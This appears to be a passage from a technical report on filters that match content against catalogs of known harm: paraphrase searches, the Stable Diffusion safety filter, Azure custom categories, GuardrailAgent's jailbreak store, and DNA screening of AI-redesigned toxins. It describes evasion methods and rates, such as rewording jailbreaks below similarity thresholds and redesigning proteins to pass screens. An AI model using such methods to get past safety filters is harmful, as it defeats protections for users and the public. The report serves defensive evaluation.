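The raters judged different passages from those in the search tests, so we can't tell whether the paraphrases the search missed were the ones that had lost their meaning. But we can work out how much this matters if we assume that 61.4% of the paraphrases in the search tests also kept all or most of the information, and that only these count as versions of the original.

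| | First test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Found, counting every paraphrase | 25% | about 60% |
| Found among true versions, if the search missed as few of them as possible | 41% | 98% |
| Found among true versions, if the search missed as many of them as possible | 0% | 35% |

In the revised test, the search found about 60 of every 100 paraphrases. Of every 100, 61.4 kept their meaning and 38.6 lost significant information. If all 60 that the search found had kept their meaning, it missed almost none of the 61.4. If the 60 included all 38.6 that had lost information, it found only about 21 of the 61.4. The result is therefore compatible with either an excellent matcher or a poor one. In the first test, the matcher missed most of the paraphrases that kept their meaning, no matter which ones it found.

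In any paraphrase test, researchers have to decide which rewritten texts still count as versions of a cataloged item, because only those can be missed matches. If they count every rewritten text, they may blame the matcher for missing content that the paraphraser had already destroyed, but if they count only close paraphrases, they may leave out the successful attacks.

The measure of whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning also has to be independent of the matcher. Krishna and colleagues reported that 88% to 99% of paraphrases kept their meaning, but they judged this with P-SP, which was also one of their two matchers. A P-SP search is likely to find a paraphrase that P-SP rates as close to the original.

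Three people checked 60 paraphrases. At the heaviest vocabulary setting, without reordering, they judged that all or most of the information had survived in 70% of their ratings. The word search found over 98% of paraphrases at that setting, so it probably also matched many that had lost something important.

A paraphrase of harmful instructions should be judged by whether a reader could still use it. It can keep nine-tenths of the information and be useless because one essential detail is wrong, or lose half and still be dangerous. A general similarity rating can't distinguish these cases. Zhang and colleagues tested whether rewritten news articles still answered specific questions, and a similar test would come closer to telling usable paraphrases from useless ones. Researchers could then report the detection rate separately for paraphrases that kept the essential information and those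 that did not.

### More rounds with newer models

Repeated paraphrasing may not keep moving a text further from its source. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight newer models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row. The wording soon began to alternate between two similar forms. GPT-4o's paraphrases were on average 81% similar, letter by letter, to those from two rounds earlier. Switching between models or prompts did not stop the cycle.

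The models that repeated themselves most also tended to keep more of the meaning. If this holds for longer texts, extra rounds of paraphrasing with a newer model may help an attacker less than they did with DIPPER. But Wang and colleagues did not search a store, and they measured meaning with a different embedding.

They found a similar cycle when models translated paragraphs into another language and back. But *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that small changes to facts and phrasing build up over repeated translations. Neither study tested whether a search could still find the original. A word search would have even more trouble with a text left in another language, which may share little with the original except names and numbers. An embedding trained on several languages would be the more natural choice.

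### Rewritten and merged scientific papers

Newer tests come from PAN, a series of text-analysis competitions. They test plagiarism detection, using human-written papers as sources rather than stored model outputs. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which entrants received pairs of papers. A language model had usually replaced some paragraphs of one paper with paraphrases from the other. The best embedding found about 80% of the copied text, but only about half of what it flagged was correct. An older method based on overlapping word sequences found 5% to 8%.

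The software was given the two papers to compare, so this task was much easier than searching a large store. Most methods found less of the copied text when the model was told to reword more heavily. On an older PAN collection, the best embedding found less than half of the copied text, partly because its way of splitting papers into paragraphs suited the new collection better.

The 2026 competition added the search and made the rewriting harder to detect. Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, had models merge two to four papers into a new one. The models first combined the abstracts and condensed them to about a third of their combined length, then wrote a full paper from the condensed abstract and the source texts. Entrants had to find the sources of 200 such papers among 100,000 articles.

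| Method | Share of sources in the top ten results |
|---|---|
| Embedding alone | 44.5% |
| Shared words alone (BM25) | 57.7% |
| Best combination of both | 85.4% |

Searching by shared words again worked better than searching with a plain embedding, probably because technical terms survive rewriting. The best system searched for each sentence separately, which helped it find sources that had contributed only part of the new paper. A provider looking for a harmful passage inside a longer, mostly harmless output would face a similar problem.

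The systems always returned a ranked list and never had to report that a paper had no source, so these results include no false-match rate and are not match rates in the sense of Krishna and colleagues' test. The organisers had also selected generated papers that still contained recoverable traces of their sources, which made the search easier.

The dispute over meaning came up here too. The organisers made a second set of 543 papers without this selection, each produced with a single prompt. They left it out of the main ranking because they could not be sure every paper still contained enough of its sources to count as plagiarism. Even in the selected set, one paper about digital health had no obvious connection with its sources, which were about making videos from stories and a type of image-recognition network. Every system failed on that paper, though it seems unreasonable to count this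 against them.

### The cost of keeping everything

Storing the outputs is a smaller problem than searching them. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT produced about a trillion tokens a month in 2023, or 5 terabytes, which would fit on a portable hard disk. Searching one month's outputs would take about 130 seconds on a laptop, and searching a year's would take about 26 minutes. A provider could spread the work over many machines, or let a teacher search only the weeks in which students were writing an essay.

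Privacy is harder to protect, because outputs often repeat what users typed. Even a service that answers only yes or no lets people test guesses about other people's conversations. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting access to trusted users, such as teachers, and restricting the number of searches. These limits would also hinder attackers who keep rewriting a text until it no longer matches. Storing only embeddings would leave less readable text in the store, but word search, which is more accurate, requires the text itself.

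Users might also ask the provider to delete their data, as European law allows, and so remove the evidence. Krishna and colleagues argue that detecting AI text could be a valid reason to refuse, though this is their interpretation of the law rather than a court ruling. A catalog of confirmed harmful outputs would avoid much of this problem because the provider would not need to keep everyone's harmless conversations.

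A catalog of only known harmful content would also be harder to abuse than a store of all outputs, which Sadasivan and colleagues point out is open to spoofing. If someone has the model paraphrase another person's essay, the paraphrase enters the store, and the real author's essay may then match it. The attacker needs only ordinary access to the model, and the attack works because the matcher is designed to tolerate paraphrases. In their tests it succeeded every time, even with a private store. Innocent text can also match without an attacker, for example when a model has recited the Gettysburg Address and someone later submits the speech.

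Regulators do not require such stores. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is voluntary. Its first draft required fingerprinting and internal logging "where necessary", but the final version makes them optional, according to the law firm Freshfields. Uko (2026) reports in *Claude will now watermark all content generated using its tools* that Anthropic has signed the code and marks Claude's outputs with watermarks and signed metadata.

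### Models that somebody else runs

A provider's store contains only what its own models have written. The provider can't use it to recognise a competitor's outputs unless the two companies share their stores, and outputs from an open model run on a private computer will never enter it. A registry of generated images has the same gap. So do watermarks that the provider adds as the model writes, since anyone running an open model can leave them out.

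*ExaGPT* (2025) compares passages with a collection of human and AI texts instead of the provider's store of past outputs. A collection of 500 pairs worked almost as well as one of 2,000. But this method measures whether a passage is more similar to human or AI writing, so it cannot show whether the passage is a version of a particular harmful text.

A catalog of harmful texts could include an open model's output once someone had found it and judged it harmful. A provider could then check its users' prompts and uploads for paraphrases of that output. But it could not check what people do with the open model itself, including using it to paraphrase a cataloged text as many times as they like.

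## Filters that compare meaning: Stable Diffusion and Azure AI Content Safety

A search for paraphrases works only if the original text is already known. A filter can also use embeddings to compare a new item with a general idea, such as the word "nude", and so block pictures that nobody has seen before. Stability AI released the image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a filter of this kind. Before the user saw a picture, the filter compared it with a catalog of 17 ideas rather than with known pictures.

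### Seventeen concepts

The filter uses CLIP, a pair of neural networks from OpenAI that turn pictures and texts into embeddings that can be compared with each other. OpenAI trained them on captioned pictures, so a picture of a dog gets an embedding near that of the words "a dog". The filter's developers chose 17 words and short phrases and stored their embeddings.

Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the rest from the code. The filter computes the embedding f(x) of a new picture x, a list of 768 numbers, and measures its cosine similarity to each stored concept cᵢ. It blacks out the picture if, for at least one concept,

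cos(f(x), cᵢ) > Tᵢ − a.

Each concept has its own threshold Tᵢ, between 0.18 and 0.22. The adjustment a is normally 0. The filter also stores three "special care" concepts, which all describe children. If a picture is close to any of them, a becomes 0.01, which makes all 17 thresholds slightly stricter.

Suppose a picture of a family on a beach scores 0.185 against "nude", which has a threshold of 0.19. The filter would normally let it through, but if the picture is also close to a special care concept, the threshold drops to 0.18 and the filter blocks it.

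Even a picture and its own description score well below the maximum of 1 in CLIP, so these thresholds are not as low as they look. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared harmless prompts with the pictures that Stable Diffusion made from them and found an average similarity of about 0.25. The paper may have used a different version of CLIP from the filter's, but if the two behave similarly, matches and non-matches fall within a narrow range, where a change of 0.01 can matter.

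### What the list left out

The developers published the 17 embeddings without the words behind them to limit users' exposure to explicit language. Anyone can run CLIP, so Rando and colleagues computed the embeddings of many candidate words and looked for ones that coincided with the stored embeddings. They identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, and a list they learned of later confirmed their result.

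All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex rather than violence or gore, so the filter did not stop any of the violent pictures the researchers generated. The special care setting did not help, because it only tightens the thresholds for the sexual concepts. A violent picture of a child also got through. Developers who built the filter into their own apps had no documentation to warn them of this gap.

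The filter also missed some sexual pictures it was meant to catch. Rando and colleagues got explicit pictures past it with prompts that required no knowledge of the list, and one of these prompts worked about half the time. An embedding summarises a whole picture, so an explicit detail in a busy scene may have little influence on it. They suggest checking parts of a picture separately.

In their tests, the filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt named Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman" instead. CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the concept "nsfw" (not safe for work). Nobody chose that association, and reading the filter's list of concepts would not have revealed it.

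### How often the checker is right

Those examples came from informal experiments, so they give no overall error rate. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested the checker on about 10,000 labelled pictures, some from the web and some from Lexica, a public gallery of AI-generated images. It scored the checker only on sexual content, using F1, which is high only when both precision and recall are high. The checker's F1 was 0.833 on web pictures and 0.727 on AI-generated ones. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.727 would mean that the checker missed about 27% of the sexual pictures and that about 27% of its flags were wrong.

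Qu and colleagues examined the generated pictures that this checker and two other nudity detectors had misjudged. Many showed nudity in the style of a painting, or combined several small pictures in a grid. The labels are also uncertain, since the three people who judged the pictures agreed only moderately on which were unsafe.

The checker did worse in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), where it matched human labels on 59.0% of 400 generated images, compared with 89.2% for an OpenAI moderation service. The sample may have included kinds of harm that the checker was not built to find. That would lower its score, but the test would still be fair for anyone using the checker as a general safety filter.

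### Adding harmless concepts to the list

A filter that blocks an item because of its single closest match can miss harmful content if an attacker lowers that one similarity score, and it can block a harmless item that happens to resemble one harmful example. Disciplined Diffusion, which Zhang and colleagues propose, instead compares each item with sets of harmful and harmless concepts. It examines the prompt before the user receives a picture.

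The method first computes the prompt's CLIP embedding. A small network then rearranges the embeddings so that harmful and harmless prompts lie further apart. Next, the method finds the 11 nearest harmful concepts and the 11 nearest harmless ones, summarises the prompt's similarity to each set, and passes the two results to a small classifier.

Suppose the closest stored concept to a prompt is harmful, with a similarity of 0.6. The 11 nearest harmful concepts have an average similarity of 0.3, while the 11 nearest harmless ones average 0.5. A filter that checked only the closest match against a threshold of 0.55 would block the prompt, but comparing the two averages favours allowing it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the closest concept to a prompt about a man licking a woman's hair was explicit, but their method left the prompt alone.

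If the classifier flags a prompt as harmful, the model still generates an image, but the software blurs the parts that contribute most to the image's similarity with the harmful concepts. The user never gets a plain refusal, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn which prompts the classifier flags.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on four sets of prompts meant to produce nudity. It reduced the number of exposed body parts by 96.7% to 99.7%, compared with 71.2% to 74.7% for the 2022 checker. But they counted body parts with NudeNet, the detector that scored lowest on generated sexual images in Qu and colleagues' test. When they used the 2022 checker to classify the pictures instead, 14% to 20% of the prompts still produced a harmful picture.

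It is also unclear how much the comparison of sets contributes. On one of the four sets of prompts, blocking every flagged prompt without any blurring removed 74.5% of the nudity, little better than the old checker's 71.2%. Yet the paper also reports that the method flags 99% of such prompts, so blocking them should have removed nearly all of it. For the complete system, one table gives 99.5% on this set and another gives 92.8%. For harmless prompts, the paper reports that picture quality stayed close to the original model's, but not how many prompts the system flagged.

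### Azure's filter for new incidents

Stable Diffusion's list was fixed, but a platform may need to block something new within hours. Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's service for screening text and images, has a feature for this called custom categories (rapid). Suppose an online marketplace notices a wave of adverts for a fake charity. It would follow Microsoft's *Use the custom categories (rapid) API (preview)* to create an "incident" with a name and a short definition, add a few of the adverts as examples, and deploy the incident. It would then send new adverts to the service, which would look for any similar to the examples. The process for images is much the same.

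Microsoft says it matches text using an embedding search and a small classifier, and images using an embedding search and a small object-tracking model. Azure also offers blocklists, but these match only exact text, so an advert with new wording would get past them.

A customer with more time can use the standard version of custom categories, which trains a new model on at least 50 examples. Training can take several hours, and the standard version works only on text. The customer can also supply harmless examples, which the instructions for the rapid version do not mention. If the marketplace also carries adverts for real charities, the rapid version may have little basis for accepting them.

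Han (2024) announced the feature in May 2024 in *Announcing Custom Categories Public Preview in Azure AI Content Safety*. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety documentation* still labels the rapid version a preview, and it is available only in some regions. The instructions give no catch rate or false-match rate, so customers must test for themselves how much an advert can change before it stops matching.

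Microsoft's *Transparency Note* warns that the service as a whole may misjudge context, miss edited harmful images, and lag behind new kinds of content. It advises customers to have people review decisions and to expect repeated adjustments to their custom categories.

### Similarity is not harm

These filters handle context poorly because an embedding mixes an item's topic, wording, tone and purpose, and a similarity score reduces all of them to one number. Harm depends mostly on purpose, which may have only a small effect on the score.

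Suppose a cheese shop wants to keep its recipe secret. Its filter should block instructions for making the cheese and allow everything else. The stored sentence is "Add lemon juice to hot milk and stir until it curdles". The simplest embedding of a sentence has one entry for every word in the language, with a 1 if the word occurs and a 0 if it doesn't. The cosine similarity of two sentences without repeated words is then

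shared words / √(words in one × words in the other).

| New sentence | Purpose | Similarity | Should the filter block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never add lemon juice to hot milk, because it curdles | Warning | 0.76 | No |
| Diners watched a chef add lemon juice to hot milk | News report | 0.57 | No |
| Sorry, I can't help you add lemon juice to hot milk | Refusal | 0.55 | No |
| Squeeze a citrus fruit into the warmed dairy, mixing as lumps form | Instruction | 0 | Yes |

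With a threshold of 0.5, the filter makes the wrong decision on all four sentences. No other threshold helps, because any setting loose enough to catch the reworded instruction also catches the three harmless sentences.

A neural network embedding would do better, since it would place "citrus fruit" near "lemon" and "dairy" near "milk". It might also move the warning a little further away. But all five sentences are about putting something sour into milk, so a network trained to detect whether texts are about the same thing would probably still place them close together.

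A harmful text in an unusual form can have an embedding far from that of the stored version. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) found in *Reflex-Guard* that encoded harmful prompts have embeddings similar to those of harmless ones, so their system has to decode such text first. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that filters that store past attacks have the same weakness and generalise poorly to new variants.

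Both groups train a classifier instead of comparing new prompts with a list. The simplest classifier that Ahmed and colleagues tested multiplies each of an embedding's 384 numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. Training can therefore give little weight to whatever reflects the topic and more to whatever separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which cosine similarity can't do because it has no learned weights. Ahmed and colleagues' system caught 95.9% of harmful prompts.

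A classifier can learn this distinction only if its training examples include it. For each new kind of harmful content, Ming and colleagues generate about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless and all on the same topic. For gambling, for example, they include both requests for help with it and texts that discourage it. If the harmless examples were on other topics, the classifier could get the right answers by recognising the topic alone. The security company Sangfor uses their system in its products. The system takes 16 to 24 hours to adapt to a new threat, including about two hours of human work, which is much slower than adding a few examples to a list.

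### GuardrailAgent's stored jailbreaks

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to ignore its safety training. It compares each new prompt with about 2,400 stored jailbreaks and scores it by the three most similar. If the score is below a threshold, a language model looks for jailbreaks the comparison missed by checking the prompt against summaries of known attack methods, taken from 30 research papers.

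The two checks together caught 93.1% of jailbreaks aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, an older open model chosen for its weak safety training. Several widely used jailbreaks are templates in which only the harmful request changes, and the system caught all of these. Two attack methods rewrite each prompt repeatedly, and the system caught 70% to 91% of their prompts, depending on the method and the model under attack.

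A list can become useful quickly when attacks repeat. In one test, Chang and colleagues started with an empty list and added jailbreaks that the input check missed but the system caught in the model's response. After about 90 jailbreak prompts, the input check was catching 80% of jailbreaks. This is encouraging for Azure's approach of starting from a few examples, at least when an incident consists of near-copies.

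The system also flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would flag 16,000. One of the flagged prompts asked for a one-day itinerary in Rome. It matched a stored "jailbreak" that, judging by the part quoted in the paper, was also an ordinary request to plan a trip, so the error was in the catalog rather than in the embedding comparison. The software had built the catalog automatically from popular public datasets, and nobody had vetted the entries.

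### Did rewording weaken the attack?

Chang and colleagues then tried to evade the list by having a language model replace words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms. They checked the similarity score after each round and stopped when it fell below the threshold. This attacker has more access than an ordinary user, who would see only whether the service refused.

| | Original prompts | Reworded prompts |
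|---|---|---|
| Fell below the similarity threshold | not reported | 232 (16.1%) |
| Got past the whole input check | about 99 (6.9%) | 48 (3.3%) |
| Jailbroke the model | about 71 (4.9%) | 20 (1.4%) |

Rewording made the attack less successful overall. Chang and colleagues suggest that making a prompt less similar to known jailbreaks also removed some of what made it work. The results give this some support, since about 71% of the original prompts that got past the input check jailbroke the model, compared with 42% of the reworded ones. But the two groups did not necessarily contain the same prompts, so some of the difference may come from which ones got through.

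Rewording could still help an attacker, even though the success rate dropped from 4.9% to 1.4%. A prompt passes the input check only if it falls below the similarity threshold, so about 99 of the original prompts must have been below it already. A sensible attacker would leave those alone and reword only the prompts that failed. Someone who tried both versions of every prompt would succeed at least 4.9% of the time, and up to 6.3% if the 20 reworded successes all came from prompts that had failed before. Rewording therefore adds between 0 and 1.4 percentage points to the attacker's success rate. That is still a good result for the defence, but it is weaker evidence that evading the filter makes an attack fail.

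Synonym substitution is also one of the easier tests for an embedding, because replacing words one at a time preserves the order of ideas and most of the meaning, both of which an embedding is supposed to capture. The heavier paraphrasing in the tests of stored model outputs reordered the content as well. Adding text to a prompt can shift its embedding too, lowering its similarity to a stored item. The synonym attack aimed only to lower the similarity score, whereas a more capable attacker would also check after each change whether the jailbreak still worked.

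Even if evasion does weaken jailbreaks, it may not weaken other harmful text. A jailbreak has to work on a model and may depend on particular phrasing, whereas a reader can follow instructions in any clear wording. Rewording to evade an output filter should therefore weaken harmful text less than it weakened the jailbreaks in this test.

### Few tests on model outputs

Researchers have tested Stable Diffusion's checker on generated pictures, but they have rarely tested stored-example filters on model-written text. GuardrailAgent includes a small test of such a filter. If a prompt passes the input check, the system compares the model's response with about 900 stored responses to earlier jailbreaks.

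To test this, Chang and colleagues selected jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful response from ChatGLM3-6B. The input check caught 86.3% of them. The output check caught 15.9% of the rest, which raised the total caught to 88.5%.

Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta, caught 13.7% of the harmful responses left after its own input check, and OpenAI's moderation service caught 3.1%. These were difficult cases, because the input check had already removed everything it detected. AutoDefense, in which several language models judge each response together, caught 47.3%, but it had no input check, so its figure also includes easier cases.

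The stored responses all came from one public benchmark, which may explain part of the low catch rate. Jailbreak prompts often reuse a template, but a harmful response depends on what the user asked for, so 900 example responses probably cover a much smaller share of the possibilities than 2,400 example jailbreaks do.

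## DNA order screening and AI-redesigned proteins

Scientists can order DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which manufactures the DNA and ships it, often within days. Before making it, the company compares the sequence with a catalog of genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Azure's custom categories and GuardrailAgent try to compare what texts mean, but DNA companies mostly compare the letters in the sequences. AI design software can now rewrite a protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the cataloged one, although the protein may still do the same thing.

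A harmful design on a computer hurts nobody until someone turns it into a physical protein or microbe, so the DNA order is a natural place to check for it. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, made this point on Microsoft Research's podcast.

### How a company screens an order

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. Their order determines how the chain folds, and the folded shape largely determines what the protein does. DNA records the order, using three letters (nucleotides) for each amino acid. Most amino acids have more than one three-letter spelling, so two different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein. Screening software therefore compares the encoded proteins as well as the DNA, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains.

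Percent identity, a common measure of similarity, is the share of positions at which two aligned sequences match. The English words PLANTER and PLASTER match at six of seven positions, so their identity is 86%.

*Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) describes the "best match" rule that many screens use. The software searches a large database of harmful and harmless sequences and flags the order if the closest entry is a sequence of concern. If the closest entry is harmless, or nothing in the database is close, the company can clear the order. Other tools look up short hashed pieces of the sequence, much as a text filter looks up n-grams.

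Governments regulate pathogens and toxins by name, so someone has to decide which sequences belong in the catalog. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry body with more than 40 members in 10 countries, has compiled a shared database. In 2025 it set up a separate group to agree on a list with outside experts, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. Catalogs mostly define sequences of concern by the organism they come from, so screens also flag harmless genes from dangerous organisms.

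An expert normally reviews a flagged order and can clear it. Companies also check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose makes sense.

Screening tools do well on natural sequences. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, report a blind test in which every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly. Specialised tools seem worth having because a general similarity search can produce many false matches. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a test of BLAST, the best-known such program, in which 34% of results wrongly pointed to a pathogen or toxin.

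### Paraphrasing a toxin

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at the company, whether openly available AI tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that it kept its structure but passed DNA order screening. Wittmann generated thousands of versions of one well-known toxin on a computer. Two large DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to check the versions with their screening software, which failed to flag them.

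An attacker needs very little access to evade the screens. Horvitz and Wittmann made the variants before the companies tested them, using free software and no inside knowledge of the screens. The method works because the screens compare sequences, and many different sequences can fold into nearly the same shape. Microsoft calls this paraphrasing, by analogy with rewording a sentence without changing its meaning.

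Listing every variant in advance is impossible. An average protein has about 300 amino acids, so there are 20³⁰⁰, or about 10³⁹⁰, possible proteins of that length. Nearly all of them would do nothing useful. Abel and colleagues cite an estimate that even a simple binding function may occur in fewer than one in 100 billion sequences. Random changes would therefore soon break a toxin, but design software can change many positions at once with some chance of preserving its shape.

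### Repair before publication

Experts called the finding the first "zero day" for AI and biosecurity, after the term for a software flaw that attackers could exploit before anyone has a fix. The researchers followed the usual practice for software flaws and told the people who could fix the problem before publishing. For ten months they worked in confidence with DNA manufacturers, developers of screening software, biosecurity organisations and government contacts.

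The researchers had to decide whom to tell. Jake Beal of RTX BBN, which makes one of the screening tools, reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within hours was already close enough to the problem to be included. A preprint appeared in December 2024, and *Science* published the full study in October 2025.

The group also held a consultation about how much to publish. Some participants wanted everything released so that others could reproduce the work, while some wanted to withhold anything that might help an attacker. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the compromise, in which researchers who want the sensitive data or code apply to IBBIS, stating their identity and purpose, and a committee of experts reviews the request. The system sorts material into tiers by potential danger, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.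 Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system, and the terms allow material to be released once the risk has passed.

*Science* accepted this arrangement, apparently the first leading journal to do so. The arrangement makes the results harder to check than those of an ordinary paper, but easier to check than claims about PhotoDNA's accuracy on real abuse images.

### What the 97% refers to

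The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), covered far more than one toxin. The researchers created more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four screening tools, heise online reports in *Study*. The tools recognised the original proteins reliably but not the variants. The developers then updated their software, which greatly improved detection but did not make it complete.

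People usually quote a 97% detection rate for the updated tools. In the preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues define this figure as the tools' average detection rate for variants that computer metrics rated as more likely to work like the natural protein. *Red-teaming as an imperative* omits that condition and says the update flagged 97% of the AI-made variants, but the figure excludes the many variants that the metrics rated as less likely to work.

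Both papers' abstracts describe detection before the updates without giving a percentage. According to the preprint, not all of the tools could reliably detect the redesigned sequences, which implies that some did better than others. It would therefore be wrong to read the 97% as a rise from zero, even though the first toxin variants had passed both manufacturers' screens.

An average can also hide a weak tool. If three tools caught every variant and the fourth caught 88%, the mean would still be 97%. A manufacturer normally relies on its own screening software, so its chance of catching a variant depends on that tool's detection rate, not the average.

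The remaining 3% is not an attacker's chance of success either, because the attacker doesn't know which variants work and would probably have to order several. If each variant had an independent 3% chance of escaping, the chance that three would all escape would be 0.03³, or about 1 in 37,000. The real chance would be higher, because variants from the same software probably tend to escape together. But each order also exposes the customer to an identity check.

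### Does a missed variant still work?

A variant that passes the screen counts as a missed match only if it is still harmful, just as a paraphrase counts only if it keeps the original meaning. Whether a protein is still harmful has a definite answer, but finding it requires making the protein and testing it. Wittmann and colleagues instead used software to predict each variant's structure and estimated from the prediction how likely the variant was to work.

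Suppose, for example, that the software rates 1,000 variants as likely to work and the updated tools flag 970 of them, for a reported rate of 97%. Laboratory tests then find that only 50 of the 1,000 work. If all 30 of the missed variants are among those 50, the tools caught just 20 of the 50 dangerous ones, or 40%. If none of the 30 works, the tools caught all 50.

The more favourable case seems closer to the truth, because heavy rewriting makes a protein harder to recognise but also more likely to fail. Some laboratory evidence supports this. In *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies* (2025), Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues redesigned and tested harmless proteins instead of toxins. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, summarise the result as showing that the design tools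 may not be good enough to produce proteins that both keep working and differ enough to evade the updated screens.

This is reassuring, but it covers only certain design tools and proteins. A toxin might tolerate more or less rewriting than the stand-ins did.

When the *Science* paper appeared, several outside experts pointed out the gap between prediction and laboratory proof. Clara Schoeder of Leipzig University counted it among the study's weaknesses. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that the risk was serious, but that getting from a sequence to a useful quantity of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Some of the variants might be impractical to make. Jens Meiler of Vanderbilt University objected that the paper gave the impression scientists had not yet dealt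 with the problem, when they had been working on it for two or three years.

### Orders in pieces

A customer might also order a gene as fragments, each of which gives the software less to compare. In the 2026 study, Wittmann and colleagues tested whether the updated tools could still recognise redesigned proteins from fragments. They cut DNA for 5,505 proteins of concern, nearly all redesigned, into about 700,000 overlapping pieces of 25 to 200 nucleotides. They did the same with 1,036 harmless proteins. A protein counted as caught if the tool flagged at least one of its pieces.

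Two of the four tools did about as well on fragments as on whole genes, down to roughly 50 nucleotides. The third missed many of the dangerous proteins, especially when the fragments were short, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones. Newer versions of the third and fourth tools did better.

The study scores the tools by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes both kinds of error into account. With TP and TN for the numbers of correct flags and correct clearances, and FP and FN for false and missed matches,

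MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect tool scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. At 50 nucleotides, the four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8. In a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless proteins, a tool that classified 90% of each correctly would score 0.8, and one that classified 75% correctly would score 0.5. The real test had five times as many dangerous proteins as harmless ones, so the scores don't convert exactly to these percentages, but the gap between tools is large. All four had earlier passed a test of recognising natural sequences of concern at this length, so a manufacturer that relied on that test could still choose a tool that does poorly on redesigned sequences.

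The researchers used only variants that at least three of the four tools had already flagged when screened as whole genes. The study therefore measures whether cutting up a recognisable variant hides it, and provides little evidence about variants the tools already miss. Developers of the screening software co-wrote both studies, and the data are available only through IBBIS, so an outside replication would be valuable.

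### Looking for function instead

Updating the tools helps only while a working variant still resembles something in the catalog. In July 2026 Wittmann and colleagues judged that design software was largely unable to produce working proteins different enough to evade the updated tools, but they expected sequence matching to become less effective as the software improved. *ADAPT* illustrates the progress in design with the first working genomes written entirely by AI, which appeared in September 2025 and were for a virus that infects bacteria. They were still similar enough to natural genomes for ordinary screening to detect them.

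Abel and colleagues propose adding software that predicts what a protein does. Predicting the function of any given protein is very hard, so they suggest ruling out one harmful function at a time. A small model might learn to recognise a single class of toxin from known examples, computer-generated variants and a wide range of harmless proteins. This model would be a classifier rather than a catalog matcher, and an expert would review any order for which it could not confidently rule out the toxin.

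Toxins are the obvious starting point because scientists understand how a toxin's structure relates to its effects better than they understand most of the ways pathogens cause disease. But a company would need many such models, and their false matches would add up. If 100 models each wrongly flagged one harmless order in 1,000, and their errors were independent, together they would flag 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, of harmless orders. Short fragments are also hard to screen. Fifty nucleotides encode only about 16 amino acids, which may be too few to show what the whole protein does, so the software might have to consider the customer's other orders.

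No function-based screen was ready for routine use in mid-2026. Training one also requires data on which changes leave a toxin working, and an attacker would want that data. Abel and colleagues propose keeping it in secure institutions and giving manufacturers only the finished model.

Google DeepMind has tried a different approach, a watermark for AI-designed proteins that is meant to preserve their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes the watermark as a proof of concept. As with text watermarks, someone trying to evade screening could choose software that doesn't add one.

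### Who has to screen

Screening began as a voluntary industry practice, and the IGSC published its first standards in 2009. In the United States, the White House issued a new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what those suppliers must do:

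- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a tool that NIST has verified
- check customers' identities and report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

New benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from federal grants for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

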